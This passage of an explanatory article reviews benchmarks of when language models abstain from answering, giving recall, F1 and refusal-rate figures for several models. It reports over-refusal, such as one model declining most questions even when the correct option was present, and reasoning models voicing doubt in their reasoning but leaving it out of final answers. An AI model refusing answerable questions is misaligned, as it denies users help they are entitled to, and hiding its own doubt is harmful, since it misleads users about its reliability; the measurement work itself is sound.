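The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Across 20 models, recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing information. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. Two reasoning models had 24% lower recall on average than the models they were built from. They often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. A longer reasoning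 budget generally improved accuracy but not abstention. Instructions describing when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate.

Later models have improved, but the benchmark is still not easy for them. OpenAI reports a recall of 0.53 for gpt-5-thinking and 0.44 for its predecessor, o3. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they had trained to abstain. Their method changes the incentive to decline by 1 − 2p, where p is the share of the model's attempts at a question that are right, which encourages refusals on hard questions and discourages them on easy ones. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall, with recall in brackets. The figures come from three pages on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results: *Abstention on AbstentionBench QAQA*,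 *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* and *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*.

| Model | False premises (QAQA) | Changed answers (FreshQA) | Unanswerable mathematics (UMWP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 66.0 (59.3) | 48.8 (35.7) | 80.9 (67.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.7 (55.6) | 75.2 (73.2) | 76.7 (62.3) |
| Gemini 3 | 75.8 (66.7) | 32.8 (19.6) | 76.7 (62.3) |
| TIAR, 8 billion parameters | 65.9 (51.9) | 68.4 (71.4) | 72.3 (56.6) |

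The small model was competitive, but the middle column may be unfair to newer models. AbstentionBench counts a FreshQA question as unanswerable if the answer changed after the latest training cutoff. If Pan and colleagues kept the labels from 2025, a model with a later cutoff could correctly give the new answer and still lose marks for not abstaining.

A model can also achieve high recall by declining too many questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) checks for this by testing eight models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with and without the correct option. ChatGPT Astra declined 63.0% of the questions when the correct option was present and 74.1% when it was missing. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol declined only 0.2% when the correct option was present. Some refusals with the correct option present may have been reasonable, since the model may not have known the answer. Removing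 the correct option raised the refusal rate by only 5.05 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

Recent models do better at avoiding mistakes on questions that have answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with 6,000 questions, using an index from −100 to 100 that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46, although Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which fits its description, Fable 5.1 was wrong on 22% of the questions and declined 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon was wrong on at most 14%, so it scored higher than Fable 5.1 because it made fewer mistakes, not because it answered more questions correctly.

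### How surveys of language models divide the subject

In their UQ survey, which ends with a brief discussion of language models, Gillis and Trappenberg separate methods that estimate uncertainty from tasks that use the estimates, such as selective prediction and OOD detection. *Know Your Limits* (2025), by Bingbing Wen and colleagues, surveys abstention in language models. Pan and colleagues say it covers methods that act during training and methods that act when the model answers. Repeated sampling is relevant to both UQ and abstention, since it gives an uncertainty estimate that a system can use to decide when to decline to answer.

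The abstention literature also covers questions that have little to do with the model's uncertainty. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts a model as abstaining correctly on a subjective question if it says that there is no single objective answer, which it can be entirely certain of. Kirichenko and colleagues exclude refusals made for reasons of safety, policy or copyright. A model that refuses for these reasons may know the answer, so neither its uncertainty nor the familiarity of the question determines whether it should reply.
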